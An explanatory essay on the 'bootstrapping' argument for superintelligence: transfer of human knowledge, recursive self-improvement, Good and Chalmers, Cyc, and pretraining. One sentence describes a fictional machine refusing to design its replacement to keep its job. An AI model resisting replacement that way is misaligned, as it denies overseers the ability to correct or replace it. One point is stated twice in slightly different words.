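# Copying Human Knowledge into Machines and Using Machines to Design Better Ones: The Bootstrapping Argument

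## The two routes and the argument that joins them

The bootstrapping argument is about how machines could become far more intelligent than people. It combines two proposals, transfer and bootstrapping. Transfer means putting knowledge or skill that people already have into a machine by writing it down for the machine, training the machine on records people have left, or copying a brain. Bootstrapping means using the intelligence a machine already has to produce a more intelligent machine, then doing the same with that one. Transfer would produce the machine that bootstrapping starts from.

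A chatbot that can explain how to treat a burn is a clear example of transfer. Doctors found out what works, somebody wrote it down, and the chatbot learned it from the text. For an example of bootstrapping, suppose a company asks an AI system to improve the software the company uses to build AI systems. The system tries a few hundred changes and keeps the ones that help. The company then builds its next system with the improved software, finds that the new system is better at many things, including improving the software, and gives it the job.

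Either route could work without the other. Copying human knowledge into a machine might succeed, but the machine might then get no further than the people who supplied the knowledge. A machine with very little human knowledge might, in principle, be good enough at improving itself to start on its own. The bootstrapping argument relies on both routes, so it can fail in more ways than a brief statement of it suggests.

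### Some vocabulary

In machine learning, a *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* is the process of adjusting them. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. In *pretraining*, each example is a stretch of text, and the model's task is to predict the next piece of it. People wrote most of that text, and a model can't predict it well without learning a good deal of what the writers knew. Pretraining is therefore the main form of transfer in current AI.

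In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes attempts, a person or a *verifier* scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier is anything that can distinguish a better answer from a worse one, such as a proof checker, the result of a game, a suite of software tests, or an experiment. It can often work without anyone knowing the answer beforehand, so reinforcement learning often comes up when people ask whether a machine could surpass its teachers.

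*Compute* is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A high score is good evidence that a system can do those tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do the job they are meant to represent.

### From the child machine to the intelligence explosion

Both routes are about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed what is now called the Turing test, considered how to build a machine that could pass it. He thought programming an adult mind line by line would take a team decades, and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so teaching could supply most of what an adult knows.

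Turing thought rewards and punishments could do part of the teaching if the machine were designed so that whatever came just before a punishment became less likely to recur, and whatever came just before a reward became more likely. But a teacher who used nothing else could convey only about as much information as the number of rewards and punishments given, and a child who had to learn a poem that way "would probably feel very sore indeed". So the machine also needs language. Similarly, in current practice, text carries most of the information and reinforcement learning shapes what the model does with it.

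Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Turing's experimenter is a person, and the procedure becomes bootstrapping when a machine takes over that role.

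In the same pages, Turing gave an early description of runaway thought, comparing an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. Most minds are like a pile below critical size, where an idea produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, it sets off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical in this sense. He described the passage as a recitation meant to produce belief and did not claim it was a convincing argument. A year later, according to the timeline of early statements in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote more bluntly that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

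The mathematician John von Neumann approached the subject through construction, asking whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains how his design makes this possible, even though the builder seems to need the whole plan of the product inside it as well as the means of building. A universal constructor builds whatever an encoded tape describes. It uses the tape twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a string to copy without interpreting it, so no description has to contain a description of itself. Given its own description, the constructor reproduces. With the right additions, its offspring can perform more complex tasks than the parent.

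Von Neumann wanted to find the threshold of complexity above which machines can evolve. Replication alone was never his goal, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, since crystals can replicate. He wrote that above some critical size the building of automata by automata "can become explosive". His construction answers the question about complexity in principle, but it leaves the question about intelligence mostly open, because improvements in an evolving line of machines come from inherited variation, not from a designer who understands the machine and sets out to make a cleverer one.

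Self-improvement was also on the agenda when artificial intelligence got its name. The AI researcher John Storrs Hall recounts in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed it among seven aspects of the problem. According to the proposal, a truly intelligent machine would "probably" improve itself.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good combined these ideas into one plan. The first step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton slightly more again. The builders would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

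Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the version that later writers quote. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

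Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This suggests he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, though it gives us very little evidence about what would happen after it was built.

Good also wrote that designing the machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. But he did not think its designers would have to solve every problem of semantics first. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which he thought could learn the meanings of words through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. The designers would have to get the general plan and a few parameters right, by trial and error if necessary. He wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it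 could later teach the instructor quickly.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1966 statement reprinted by Scientific American that a program with a model of its own workings could use its problem-solving ability to improve itself. The programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" for this, he wrote, and could improve only much simpler programs. People would first have to devise programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and then "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

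### The argument in five premises

The reasoning in these early texts is compressed, and it is easier to test if each thing it needs has its own line:

1. People can transfer enough human intellectual ability to a machine.
2. A machine can surpass its teachers.
3. Designing and improving such machines is among the things it can do.
4. The gains continue, with each successor improving the next by enough.
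5. Nothing else that the work needs holds it back.

If all five hold, and nobody stops the process, machines end up far beyond human intelligence.

The word "enough" means different things in premises (1) and (4). In (1), it means enough ability to begin the work described in (3), which might be less than everything a person can do, or might be nearly all of it. In (4), it means that the gains do not shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to little. Premise (5) covers whatever the work needs besides intelligence: computers, time for experiments that cannot be rushed, money, and human labour for the parts that machines cannot yet do.

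Good's famous paragraph states (3) explicitly, in the clause about the design of machines. (1) and (2) follow from its definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that already outdoes everybody. The paragraph offers no support for (4) and (5) beyond the word "unquestionably". Elsewhere in the paper, Good gives a thin argument for (2). He found it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

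Hall explains why (4) needs a separate argument. Suppose that human beings can, given time, build a machine exactly as intelligent as they are. That machine can then build another at the same level. It doesn't follow that either the people or the machine could keep building better machines without limit. A series of equally intelligent machines satisfies (1), and arguably (3), but involves no increase in intelligence. Hall mentions that many AI researchers of his time thought unlimited self-improvement was a mistaken idea, which they called the bootstrap fallacy.

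Good himself acknowledged in his 1962 essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope for an explosion in science would rest on specially bred human geniuses. In a note to the essay, he speculated that a brain above a certain size might run into insurmountable organisational problems. Still, he considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. The book's editor was less sure, and commented that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. This is an objection to the step from more intelligence to more results, and it applies to AI research as much as to any other science.

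On (5), Good worried about the price of the first machine. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would pay more than a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine. He addressed the cost of the later machines only with the word "economical" in his instructions to the baby Newton. This assumes that a cleverer designer finds cheaper designs, which may be true but is a separate assumption.

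### Chalmers's version

Academic philosophers mostly paid the argument little attention until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out with premises and a conclusion. He defines three grades of machine. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++.

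Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent it. Good had already come across one in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design its replacement because it wanted to keep its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers used "before long" in the first premise to mean within centuries, and "soon" in the other two to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

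Chalmers's most useful addition is a requirement on the step from AI to AI+. The method that produced the AI has to be *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems by doing so. Biological reproduction, the standard method of making human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, has the same problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy. Emulated brains might still help, by running on fast hardware or by teaching researchers how thinking works, but reaching AI+ would then require some other method. Chalmers expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible.

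This makes premise (2) depend on how people achieve premise (1). If transfer works by copying, it may well stop at the level of what it copies. Pretraining on human text is hard to classify. It is machine learning, which Chalmers counts as extendible because people can improve the algorithm and prolong the learning, but the model learns to imitate human writing, which makes pretraining somewhat like emulation.

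His case for the last step, from AI+ to AI++, is a proof by induction. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than any human AI₁, and its creator AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Assume that whenever a system is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, it can create a system that is more intelligent than anything its creator could make, again by at least δ. Then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, and enough steps of at least δ will reach AI++.

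The argument depends on its middle assumption, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He names several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that last case, the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … converges to about 1.21. Each machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but even infinitely many generations would produce a total gain of only about 21%, not an intelligence explosion.

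The percentages also assume a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so only measures close to the intuitive notion of intelligence are of interest. He then shows how to make the argument without the term "intelligence". It needs only some capacity G, where an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G, and some capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. This version seems to me more robust, because people can at least try to measure programming ability.

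 This is probably the sturdier version, because programming ability is something that people can at least try to measure.

It also shows that "enough" in premise (1) could mean less than full human ability. Chalmers notes that a system well below the human level would be enough to start from if it could improve itself or design better systems. He adds that humans are the clearest example of anything that can do this, and that less intelligent systems may not be able to.

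His first two steps correspond to premises (1) and (2), and his third combines (3) and (4). Premise (5) has no fixed place in his scheme. He remarks in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the system never had the relevant capacity, and that the difference hardly matters for his purposes. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the process would really run, because a shortage of computers is much more ordinary than a nuclear war.

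### A faster mind and a better mind

A machine could outdo people by thinking the same thoughts faster or by having thoughts that people could not have. These are easy to confuse, and Chalmers separates them by stipulating that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which sets out to supplement Chalmers's analysis, also separates them while working out what an intelligence explosion could mean.

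Chalmers traces a separate argument, for an explosion in speed, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and, in a more concise form, to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four years, even if no designer is cleverer than the first.

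Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (A factor of a thousand in ten years requires speed to double every year. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32.) Hall admits that it would be hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human mind. But he points out that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. Extra time does not help a mind that lacks the ability a task requires. So he wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

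Hall's own answer blurs the distinction somewhat. Individual scientists are limited and get stuck in their ways, but science has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn, because the community can try many ways of thinking and keep the ones that fit. The same would be true of a machine that could emulate a whole scientific community. On this view, speed and numbers can largely substitute for quality, as long as each member of the community is about as able as a research scientist. Hall took this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, since people would first have to bring machines up to that level and then run many of them.

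The distinction also matters for premise (5). Faster thinking shortens only the parts of the work that consist of thinking. A researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast must still wait a month for the result of a month-long experiment.

### Recursive self-improvement, acceleration and explosion

Three further terms often pass for one another, and they differ in how much of the argument they need.

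*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People can still do most of the work. For example, AI tools might save a laboratory's staff a tenth of their working time, which the staff use to build better tools that save them somewhat more.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The laboratory just described might not achieve this. If each new generation of tools is harder to build than the last, the time saved may at most offset the added difficulty, and progress will hold steady or slow down. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computers every year may well speed up, but its acceleration isn't self-sustaining because it would stop when the laboratory stopped adding people and machines.

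An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid escalation of machine capability driven by recursive self-improvement. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes it as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. No one has specified how rapid the escalation must be. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out that Good's notion mainly described the beginning, a short transition from human-level machines to significantly more capable ones, and left the later speed and final extent open.

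Some writers use "singularity" to mean something much stronger, growth to infinity in a finite time. In Chalmers's example, each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could go on forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers adds that known physics forbids this, and he uses "singularity" for the milder idea.

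Recursive self-improvement requires only that premise (3) be true to some degree. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires (4) and (5), in a quantitative form that later authors express in growth equations. Even a lot of evidence that AI systems are helping to build AI systems therefore doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating if no more people or computers were added.

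## Writing human knowledge into a machine by hand

The most direct way to meet premise (1), which asks people to transfer enough of their intellectual ability to a machine, is to write that ability out as a program. Turing worked out roughly how long this would take. He doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his test, at least against a blind judge. (He thought most of the brain's storage went on visual impressions.) He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people who kept up that rate for fifty years would produce

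60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits,

a little over half of what he took the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain.

That is 3,000 person-years of work with no days off, and Turing added that it would be enough only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Hall suspected that a billion digits was too few, but he didn't find the labour estimate far-fetched given modern programming tools.

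Turing meant his child machine to save most of this labour. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Hall estimates this work at a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

Hall also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the numbers. Adults can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone who writes a complete adult mind by hand has to include those abilities. If programmers can write them, they might as well do that first and let the machine learn the rest. If they can't, they will build a mind that has everything except the ability to grow. Hall thought in 2007 that AI research was close to producing such a mind.

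This assumes that a program that can learn could learn a great deal starting with almost no knowledge. The people behind the largest attempt to write human knowledge into a machine by hand thought it couldn't.

### Reasoning from written facts

Turing mentioned a version of the child machine with a complete system of logic built in. Its store would consist mostly of definitions and propositions, and it would use *rules of inference*, which are patterns for deriving new propositions from old ones. Suppose the store contains "Everything that teacher says is true" and "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'". The machine can derive the command "Do your homework now", and it is built to carry out any command that it classes as well established.

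In 1958 John McCarthy, who had helped to write the Dartmouth proposal, designed a program along these lines. McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense*, called it the Advice Taker, because people would improve it by telling it things, without having to rewrite it. His example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. In slightly simplified form, the programmer supplies these sentences:

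- The desk is at home, and the car is at home.
- Home is in the county, and the airport is in the county.
- A person can walk between any two things at home.
- A person with a car can drive between any two places in the county.
- If a person can get from A to B and from B to C, he can get from A to C.
- I am at the desk, and I want to be at the airport.

The first and third sentences give "I can walk from the desk to the car". The second and fourth give "I can drive from home to the airport". The fifth joins the two trips. Since the whole journey ends where the man wants to be, the program concludes that he should take the first step, `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

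McCarthy deliberately left the sentence "It is possible to drive from my home to the airport" out of the program's starting facts. A county with 1,000 places has about half a million pairs of places, and nobody remembers a separate fact about each pair. Giving the program all of them at the start would be cheating. The general rule about driving replaces the whole list. Hand transfer looks feasible because a few well-chosen rules like this can stand for a huge number of facts.

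In the discussion that followed the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, a publication that I. J. Good had recently proposed. He argued that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, because a taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight. It also depended on the time of day, when the man had to be at the airport, how far away the airport was and how fast the car could go. Making the deduction sound, he said, would multiply its complexity "by many orders of magnitude". He also asked how a machine, even if it could hold countless millions of facts, would pick out the few that mattered for a particular problem.

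McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but he believed that the simple one already raised the conceptual difficulties and that adding the complexity would be easy after solving them. He did not explain in his reply how the machine would choose its premises.

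Turing had noticed the same difficulty. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic permit many steps, and the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", both of whom reason correctly. He suggested giving the machine further propositions about which steps to prefer, such as one telling it not to use a method once a quicker one has been found, and thought the machine might work out some of these itself.

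According to Hall, the Advice Taker inspired much good work on planning and knowledge representation, but it never showed the general ability to learn that it was proposed to achieve. He found that later systems that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, while the general ones "learned" when somebody programmed them.

### Expert systems

Researchers had more success when they gave up generality. An *expert system* is a program that applies hand-written rules from a single specialty, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, used an early example, Dendral, to show where such programs get their power. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build it at Stanford. Dendral worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. For a molecule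 with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, each added body of knowledge reduced the number of structures it had to consider:

| Knowledge in use | Structures left |
|---|---:|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

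A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched the original list in the same time, but talking to chemists was cheaper. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of a field and much less from ingenious methods of reasoning. The medical program Mycin used a very simple method, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for rules that would establish it, and it became the model for a large family of expert systems.

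Getting the knowledge out of the experts was slower. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to be performed competently, but the experts didn't have those rules ready to dictate. The builders wrote down what they could, ran the program on real cases, and showed the results to an expert. When the expert spotted a mistake and explained what was wrong, the builders added or changed a rule, then repeated the process. Most of the rules came from these corrections.

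The resulting programs worked within their specialties, but their performance collapsed just outside them. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted over a thousand profitable ones by 1987, which is evidence that people can transfer some expertise to machines by hand. But a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Similarly, if somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine could still handle a large part but that a small one might fall through. A factory scheduling program could not adapt in this way, because its builders had chosen one level of detail and left everything else out.

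Connecting many expert systems didn't help either. Each one simplified time, space and people's beliefs in its own way, so translating between larger systems took more knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the systems lacked knowledge that everybody has, such as that water flows downhill, living things get diseases, and cars aren't living things.

### Cyc and the plan to stop writing by hand

Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc in 1984 to write this common knowledge down. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, focusing more on what the writer had assumed readers already knew than on what each sentence stated. If an article mentions that turning ore into metal consumes coke, a reader can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. The team would record that, and then the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more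 than their inputs.

Their paper gives a two-sentence story to show how much of this knowledge ordinary reading requires: Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened. A reader can easily tell that Wellington heard of Napoleon's death and outlived him, but a program can't derive either conclusion without further facts, including that a death saddens only people who have learned of it, and that dead people don't learn things. Lenat (1995) lists other examples, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. He thought a million or so such facts were so basic that even children's books would leave them out. If he was right, their absence would also be a problem for a machine that learned from text.

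The 1987 paper treats hand-coding as the first of three stages:

1. People slowly write a large, broad knowledge base.
2. Once the system contains enough, it adds to its knowledge faster by reading and by absorbing databases.
3. When it reaches the frontier of human knowledge, where nobody can tell it anything more, it goes on by discovery and runs research projects of its own.

This is itself a bootstrapping argument. The machine would improve itself by adding to its knowledge instead of designing a successor, but it would still use what it knew to learn more, and it would eventually surpass its teachers.

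Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for this order of work on the grounds that learning depends on what the learner already knows. They called this a Catch-22, since a system that starts with little knowledge can't learn much quickly. They blamed it for the failure of Lenat's earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, which they compared to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. Children can learn a lot despite starting with hardly any knowledge, because evolution has prepared their brains to learn the facts worth learning, and the images they learn from are already sorted by the visual system into edges, shapes and motion. On this view, Turing's blank notebook was a bad model of a child, and Hall's advice to program the learning first would achieve little.

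People can code knowledge by hand at a roughly constant rate, *h*. Let *r*(*K*) be the rate at which the system can learn by reading when it already holds an amount *K* of knowledge. The plan works only if *r* overtakes *h* at some amount *K*\*, and *K*\* is small enough for people to reach by hand.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought *K*\* was within reach because they estimated, in three ways, that an adult knows only about a million things. An encyclopedia with 30,000 articles, at 30 concepts per article, gives 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Minsky supposed that a growing child stores four lasting memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the paper's 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. The system would need perhaps 20% to 50% of the total, because people soon give up on a listener who keeps failing to recognise what they mention.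 The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since each depends on what somebody decided to count as one concept.

From this they forecast that the first stage would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Reading might take another decade and would bring the system to human breadth and depth. They described the evidence for the importance of knowledge as overwhelming, the basis for the three stages as moderate, and the case for finishing within the century as only suggestive. They left premise (4) open, saying that nobody would find out whether discovery speeds up or slows down beyond the frontier until a program got there.

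Cyc never became able to educate itself, although Cycorp, the company that took over the project, did work on this second stage. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* (Curtis, Baxter and colleagues) describes a prototype built on Cyc that tried to acquire rules from text. The prototype came out of a small programme, funded by the US military research agency DARPA, to find out whether autonomous learning from text was feasible. Under the original plan, such learning was to have become the main source of Cyc's knowledge within about a decade. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was at last ready for use, a much weaker achievement than being able to educate itself, after Lenat had spent 31 years building it.

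The fullest later assessment of Cyc is an essay by Yuxi Liu, based on archival research, which Tsai (2025) quotes at length in *Obituary for Cyc*. Liu puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, its cost at $200 million and the labour at 2,000 person-years. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted did not happen, and Liu concludes that the project failed. The labour was ten times the 1987 forecast for the first stage and two thirds of Turing's estimate for the whole job. The size is harder to compare with the forecast because Lenat and Feigenbaum counted concepts, and one concept can appear in dozens of assertions.

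How this bears on premise (1) depends on why the crossover didn't come. *K*\* might exist but lie far above 30 million assertions. Or the knowledge might have been in the wrong form. Wolfram (2023) takes roughly this view in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks other than logic, though he has spent much of his own career building one. Lenat and Feigenbaum might also have been wrong to think the known methods of reasoning were good enough, in which case no amount of knowledge would have made the machine start learning. Cyc was a single project that never varied these factors separately, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. But it is strong evidence against the forecast that a decade or two of hand-coding would be enough.

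Common sense is still important. In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, Marcus argued that Lenat's goal of getting machines to represent and reason about everyday knowledge still had to be met, though Marcus didn't expect Cyc itself to replace language models. Developers of language models try to capture much of the same knowledge by training them on text, without anyone writing out the facts as logical sentences.

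### Knowledge that people can't write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a physicist's formula for balancing a bicycle won't teach anyone to ride. If much of human ability is like this, a programmer who asks experts for their rules will miss a lot of it.

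The way people built expert systems partly answers this. An expert doesn't need to state a rule in advance if she can recognise a mistake and say what is wrong with it, and people drew out a good deal of unstated knowledge this way. But the method works only for knowledge that people can put into words when prompted. For perception and movement, Lenat and Feigenbaum aimed only to give Cyc enough knowledge to understand people engaged in these activities. It could then represent the fact that a cyclist who stops pedalling will slow down, but it couldn't ride a bicycle. This limit may not matter much to the bootstrapping argument, since designing software takes little physical skill, but it would matter if good researchers also can't explain how they choose which experiment to try next.

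Turing had already considered a broader form of the objection, that no set of rules could say what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when a fault makes a traffic light show red and green together. He agreed that nobody could write such a complete set of rules of conduct. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body reacts, as in "if you pinch him he will squeak". The lack of complete rules of conduct doesn't show that there are no such laws, and a machine could obey laws of behaviour that nobody had written down.

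This argument supports the possibility of intelligent machines but does little to justify writing them by hand. It fits the child machine much better, since Turing expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rule, so Polanyi's objection mostly doesn't apply. It still needs examples that show the skill, though, and millions of pages about cycling contain very few records of how a rider shifts her weight.

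Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people usually see what matters in a situation without first going through a list of facts. A rule-based program needs a rule for picking out the relevant facts, another for determining when that rule applies, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already familiar with the human world.

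Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that a strategy for finding relevant facts is itself a piece of knowledge, so people can add it to the base like any other. They proposed to put off the details until Cyc was finding useful analogies by slow, large searches. The team could then work out what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and write that down too. This doesn't really meet Dreyfus's objection, because the program would still have to select the right piece of advice about selection. But the regress arises only if every choice needs a written rule. Training can give a machine a way of selecting without consulting rules, so this part of Dreyfus's argument is much stronger against Cyc than against a system that learns. His claim that understanding depends on bodies and needs, if true, also counts against a machine trained on text, which has neither.

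Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticized Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper at length in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that they went from very general claims about the power of knowledge straight to the details of encoding it, without a theory of how a representation comes to be about anything. In his view, what a sentence means depends on the situation and on what someone is using it to do, so a store of sentences that people compile first and use later would lack part of what makes human knowledge count as knowledge.

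Lenat and Feigenbaum had already defended working without such a theory in their 1987 paper. They thought that formalising too early hides surprises, and that researchers learn more by building a large system and seeing where it breaks. When the Cyc team found time, space or belief hard to represent, they built whatever the next encyclopedia or newspaper article required. They later divided the knowledge base into many separate contexts, so that a sentence could be true in one and false in another. This partly answers Smith's point about situations, but it doesn't give the system a stake in any of them. If Smith is right that knowledge has to come from taking part in the world, his objection applies about equally to Cyc and to a model trained only on text, but much less to a machine that acts and learns from the results.

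## Copying knowledge from human text and human brains

A model can learn from pretraining that ice melts in a hot pan, without anyone writing a rule about ice. Cyc's builders would have had to write one.

### How predicting text transfers knowledge

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *prediction loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

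loss = −ln *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all the text.

Suppose a model is reading "She dropped the ice into the hot pan and it melted" and has to predict the word after "it". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a vocabulary of only three words. Early in training, the model might give the highest probability to "froze", because "ice" and "froze" often occur close together.

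| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| melted | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| froze | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| sang | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

The model computes a score for each word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. To reduce the loss, a training step raises the right word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its own *p*. In the step shown in the table, the loss drops from −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61 to −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

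In a real model, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting numbers called *weights*. These weights also produce the predictions for other sentences, so a correction about ice can change what the model predicts about butter.

Predicting text well often takes some knowledge of what the text is about. For example, there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a model that had memorised the sums in its training text would fail on the rest. A procedure for addition works for all of them and takes up less room in the weights. Similarly, a model can more easily predict the last paragraph of a court judgment if it can work out which side has the better case.

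But training reinforces anything that reduces the loss, and loose associations between words often reduce it a good deal. It also reinforces copying people's mistakes, since a model predicts text containing a popular misconception more accurately if it reproduces the misconception. We therefore can't tell from a low loss how much a model has learned about the world.

### Demonstrations and distillation

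A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so if it is given a question, it may write four more questions instead of an answer, as if the text were an exam paper. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it on demonstrations. They pay people to write good answers to a range of requests, then train the model to predict those answers, using the same loss as before. The demonstrations contain far less text than the pretraining data, so they probably add little general knowledge. They mostly teach the model which of the many kinds of writing it can already imitate it should produce.

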